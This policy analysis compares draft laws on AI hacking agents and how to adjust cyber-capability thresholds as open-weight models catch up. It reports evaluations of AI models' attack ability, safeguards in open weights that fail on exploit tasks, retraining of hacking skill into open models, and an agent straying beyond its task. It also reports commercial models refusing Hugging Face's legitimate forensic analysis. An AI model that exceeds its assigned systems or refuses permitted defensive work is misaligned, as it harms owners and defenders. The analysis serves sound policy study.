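The "right results" are judgements. For example, many website owners would object to the uninvited researcher. The totals also depend on which cases are on the list, and the technique draft would do better if more of them involved criminals.

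The technique draft covers every defender, much as the 2013 definition of intrusion software did. A drafter could add an exemption for each case, but the exemptions would then determine nearly all of what the rule restricts. But this is the only draft that stops the spyware sale, so a much shorter list of techniques could be useful.

Under the capability draft, whether someone needs a licence depends on which agent they picked, regardless of what they did with it. If the company ran the same audit with the basic agent, it would no longer need a licence. The hospital's attacker needs no licence because old, published exploits don't require a strong agent. A threshold based on measured capability is better suited to setting developers' duties than to deciding what users may do.

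The effect draft makes the fewest errors because it allows any work the system's owner has agreed to. But the table makes it look better than it is, because "caught" in the hospital case means only that the attack was illegal.

It misjudges the botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because it treats the owner as the only source of authority. The Council of Europe's commentary leaves room for states to act under lawful government authority, and Germany is planning wider powers of this kind for its federal police, according to a comment by the think tank interface. But an exemption for anything a government authorises would also protect many users of the spyware console. In *Trojaner II* (2025), Germany's Bundesverfassungsgericht held that a power to monitor people by breaking into their devices is a very serious interference with their rights. A narrower exemption could require a court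 order that specifies the purpose, the systems and an end date. For a botnet, the order could allow police to remove the malware but not to read anyone's files.

The case of the found password, like the Hugging Face break-in, raises the problem of intent. Under the basic British hacking offence, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the access was unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough. A user whose agent went beyond its task would therefore probably not be guilty. The effect draft, by contrast, would hold that user responsible for an accident.

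### Weaknesses in mathematics

None of the drafts covers the cryptography case, which comes from a real announcement. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US "post-quantum" standards, newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

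The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a program with no coding mistakes would still have them. The technique draft misses them if "vulnerability" means a flaw in software or hardware. The capability draft tests attacks on servers, and a model could fail those tests while being excellent at mathematics. The effect draft does not apply because someone who uses only their own computers to work out a new attack affects nobody else's.

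The usual exemption for vulnerability disclosure doesn't fit either. PHP's maintainers could fix its flaws, but no single maintainer can repair an algorithm that the whole internet uses. Everyone who relies on it has to move to another, and telling all of them would also tell attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving until the first half of 2027, even after bringing their plans forward by several years.

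The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. This is understandable, but the National Security Agency (NSA) both protects and intercepts communications, so a secret report could also help it read other countries' messages. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA and two other federal bodies said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true, but they gave the public little to act on. A bank, for example, could not use them to decide which of its systems to replace first.

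Anthropic had handled earlier findings much more openly. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is now choosing new cryptographic algorithms.

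It is therefore reasonable to draw the line at algorithms people already rely on. Both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also block academic cryptographers, who attack algorithms to find out whether they can be trusted. A developer could let its models attack proposed and weakened algorithms, and help vetted researchers attack those in use. It would also need a plan for reporting the findings.

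### Revising the effect draft

The effect draft is the best one to revise because it already leaves most defenders alone. This version is again only an illustration.

1. **Permission.** Nobody may knowingly use an AI agent to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator, or a court order that states the purpose, the systems and an end date.
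2. **Uninvited research.** Clause 1 does not apply to a person who does no more than is needed to confirm a flaw in a system open to the internet, keeps nobody else's data, demands no payment and reports the flaw to the owner within seven days.
3. **Supply.** Nobody may supply an agent, or software for directing one, if they know or have reason to know that the recipient will use it to break clause 1.
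4. **Operation.** Whoever runs an agent must confine it to systems it may enter, record what it does, and promptly tell the owner of any system it enters by mistake.
5. **Development.** A developer must secure a model, and control access to its offensive abilities, if the model passes a published test of attacks on servers or can find practical attacks on widely used cryptography. The developer must still offer those abilities to vetted users for work that clauses 1 and 2 allow.

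Clause 1 now permits the botnet takedown, and clause 3 stops the spyware sale. The found password falls under clause 4, so the user is not treated as a criminal, but whoever runs the agent must report what happened. Clause 5 covers the cryptography model. Without the clause's last sentence, a developer might respond by refusing everyone, which would repeat the capability draft's mistakes with auditors and testers.

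Clause 2 lets an outsider confirm a flaw, which the British plan would not allow. Suppose a researcher suspects that a shop's website shows customers each other's orders. An agent could open two accounts, place an order from one and try to read it from the other. If the second account could read the order, that would prove the flaw without exposing a stranger's data. A criminal caught halfway through an intrusion might claim to be planning a report, but that would be hard to believe if they had copied thousands of other people's orders.

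The revised draft gives the right result in all ten cases, but that is weak evidence because the cases shaped its wording. A drafter should also test it on cases that weren't used in the revision. For instance, someone might release an agent that breaks into unpatched servers to patch them. Clause 1 forbids this, probably rightly, since a faulty patch could bring down a hospital's systems just as an attack could.

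In a harder case, a security firm's agent enters a criminal's server to find out whose data the criminal has stolen. Clause 1 forbids that too, unless a court agrees, because the criminal has not given permission. If the criminal rented the server, the company that owns it could give permission within hours. If the criminal hijacked it from someone abroad who doesn't answer emails, the firm would have to wait for a court, and the criminal could move the data in the meantime.

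## Keeping a threshold useful when open and foreign models catch up

Once anyone can download an agent that takes control of patched servers, cutting off a closed model with the same skill does little to stop attackers and still takes a tool away from defenders. AI had not reached this point in June 2026, when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month that it had, but the argument was much stronger by December.

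After open and foreign models catch up, a threshold can still trigger duties such as protecting weights and reporting incidents, but restrictions on access become much harder to justify.

### How far behind open and cheaper models are

AISI estimates the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open one matches, then comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

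Other testers get similar figures. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined cyber index and places the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

The newest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, from June, on three new cyber ranges. One of these, Doing Life, is more realistic than *The Last Ones* because it has antivirus software on every machine and follows basic security guidance. Kimi completed the whole attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight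 Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that the two models are equal. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and two with a rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. The gap may also be wider for writing exploits. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in July, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent.

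Open models can lag closed ones by more or less in general ability than in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score on the day its weights came out matched one that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, the lag was about five months. GLM-5.2 lagged more in general ability than in hacking. CAISI matched its overall ability with that of a model six months older and its cyber ability with that of a model four months older. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, so the company may have widened Kimi's cyber gap deliberately.

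After an open model is released, other people can train cyber skills back into it. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes extra security training that raised Qwen 3.5, an open model, from 29.6 to 58.1 per cent on CyberGym. A regulator who records an open model's score on release day may therefore underestimate how capable a model attackers will have a few months later.

Price matters as well as peak ability. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, although repeated runs only help if the model has some chance of success. In early 2026, open models often had little chance. Albert Ziegler of the security firm XBOW said in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson,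 2026) that open models used to get lost on long tasks. Now a cheaper model with more time can sometimes outperform a frontier one.

### Foreign availability and the encryption precedent

In export law, this problem is known as "foreign availability", and the usual precedent is encryption. Under US regulations, an item has foreign availability when buyers can get enough of a comparable product from a non-US source to make the export control ineffective.

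In the 1990s American companies could generally export only weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys, because the government wanted to be able to read foreign communications. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long. When President Clinton took commercial encryption off the arms list in 1996 and put it under the Commerce Department, he specified that the controls would not be lifted just because similar products were available abroad.

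Foreign companies supplied the encryption that US export controls restricted. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software firms were losing sales, online shops needed secure payments, and many members of Congress wanted the controls relaxed. A federal appeals court also ruled that requiring a license to export encryption source code violated free speech rights, though it later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case.

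In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on encryption. After a one-time review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government. Officials kept the review, some reporting duties and licences for certain sales to foreign governments.

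The precedent supports dropping controls that only move customers to foreign suppliers, but AI agents differ from encryption in several ways:

- Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. An attack agent acts on other people's machines, so its spread does not make everyone safer in the same way.
- A good foreign cipher was as strong as an American one and stayed that way. An open model typically matches what closed models could do some months ago, so a finding of foreign availability has to specify an ability and a date.
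- A customer who bought an encryption program kept it. With hosted AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* points out, access crosses the border while the weights stay put, and the company can withdraw access later.
- Encryption ran on an ordinary computer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, so many people who can download the model can't run it themselves.

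Regulating model weights may raise the same free-speech problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme.

Some critics point to a more recent example, American chip controls. An article in Lawfare calls them a cautionary tale because Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of restrictions. Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But usage depends heavily on price, and nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with unlimited chips.

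### What a lead of five months buys

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The PHP case suggests that this period is short.

Suppose vetted defenders get a new closed model, and an equally capable open model arrives 150 days later. If each fix takes 81 days, as PHP's did, maintainers can publish a fix before the open model arrives only if defenders find the flaw in the first 69 days. If maintainers cut the time per fix to 30 days, defenders have 120 days to search.

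After a fix is published, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before users receive the update. The lead matters much less at this stage, because the fix reveals the flaw and a weaker model may be enough to write the exploit. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee used GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A restriction on Mythos would not have prevented this, but releasing the code and the update together would have made it harder.

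Delay helps even less where nobody will install a fix, as on the many unpatched PHP machines. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) reports that opportunistic attackers still do well with years-old flaws, and had seen no rise in the use of zero-days by September. Delaying attackers' access to a better model therefore makes little difference to these victims.

Commey gives a way to calculate what a head start is worth. It gives defenders an exclusive advantage only if they put protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the model's public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which well-equipped attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the head start. If both events are equally likely at any moment, the chance that defenders finish first is:

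μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get the capability through theft, copying or a rival's release. With a five-month head start, defenders who need a year on average to deploy have a 29 per cent chance of finishing first. If they need only three months, the chance is 71 per cent. Doubling the head start to ten months would raise the slower defenders' chance only to 41 per cent, so helping them fix flaws and install patches may be more useful than extending the restriction. These rates are illustrative, and Commey says nobody has measured the real ones.

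Restrictions also delay some people more than others. In the same baseline, defenders outside the vetted group take 1.43 years to find a substitute. After one year, 61 per cent of the well-equipped attackers would have one, but only 50 per cent of those defenders. Most casual criminals have no other route to a strong model, so a restriction may hold them back for as long as it lasts.

### Five ways to revise a threshold

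| Method | Who could run it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | A legislature sets it and a testing agency applies it | Ordinary models pass it, and the rule covers tools that everyone has |
| Line that moves with the best open model | A testing agency such as CAISI or AISI | Each open release permits more dangerous closed ones |
| Scheduled review | A regulator, with advice from defenders | Models change faster than the timetable, or the regulator lacks staff |
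| Expiry unless renewed | A legislature, or a regulator that must give reasons | Renewal becomes automatic, or a useful rule lapses in a political dispute |
| Emergency power | A minister or export agency | Officials use it without clear reasons, or keep it in force indefinitely |

A fixed threshold is predictable but soon becomes outdated. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the longest hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten that pace. Even at the estimated rate, that length would grow about 34-fold in two years. A threshold set at today's frontier would by then cover many ordinary products.

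A threshold stays relevant to added risk if it moves as publicly available tools improve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks works this way. The scale gives a jailbreak a score of zero if a publicly available tool produces an equivalent result in reasonable time, without extra expert help.

A threshold that rises with the best open model has no upper limit. Suppose that model can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and open models improve at AISI's February rate. The threshold would allow closed models that complete 47-hour tasks after one year and tasks of about 275 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after two. It would rise this far without any official deciding that such models were safe. A developer could also raise the threshold for its own closed product by publishing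 an open model.

Regulators could reduce this risk by using the moving line only to decide when to restrict access, and keeping a fixed line for testing, security and incident reports. They could also set a ceiling above which a restriction would not automatically end when an open model matched the restricted one. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as good at hacking as they could make it, then compared it with other models (a moving line) and with OpenAI's High threshold (a fixed line).

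Scheduled reviews need to be frequent. Open models are four to seven months behind, so an annual review could leave a restriction in place for half a year after it had lost its purpose. A regulator could instead review restrictions every quarter, and again whenever an open model passes a published test.

Expiry puts the burden of justifying a restriction on whoever wants to keep it, but officials can get around it. When the US Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, presidents kept its regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. An expiry clause for AI should therefore prevent officials from reviving the same restriction under another law without new evidence.

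An emergency power is the only one of the five that can respond to a surprise within a day. The June 2026 letter had no end date and no published test for lifting it. A better version might lapse after 30 days unless officials show that the model still gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

### Whether to cover open-weight models

The White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which are the hardest to control once released. Safeguards built into the weights offer little protection even before anyone removes them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's December test.

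Some defenders, however, depend on these models. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agents. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies the company's first choice as Anthropic's Opus. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence and stolen credentials away from outside companies. Commey reports that Hugging Face then recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model ready as a fallback.

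Open models are also good enough for much defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on threat intelligence and found that the best open models matched the best closed ones when they had enough turns to finish. One did so at a small fraction of the cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that users of open models still pay for computing, engineering and checking results, and that a cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall.

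Countries without a leading AI company can fall back on open weights if they lose access to other models. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend open weights as one protection against another sudden loss of access like the one in June, along with negotiated guarantees and better basic security.

People disagree about how much harm open models have caused so far. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level without much visible damage. After the PHP flaws and a run of other serious disclosures in October, Lambert largely kept that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous about it. A month or two without a disaster is weak evidence either way, since attackers need time to adopt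 new tools.

A national rule also has limited reach. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls can work only at particular chokepoints. The United States could stop its own companies from publishing weights, but the leading open models are Chinese. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American ban would therefore leave defenders more dependent on Chinese models and do little to hinder attackers. China could also restrict its own developers, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness against security.

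A government could regulate the publication of weights without banning it. Developers could test a model after training it further for hacking, as OpenAI did, and offer it to defenders through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Moonshot waited 11 days between opening access to Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. A 90-day wait would have given PHP enough time to complete its 81-day fix if somebody had found the flaws in the first nine days.
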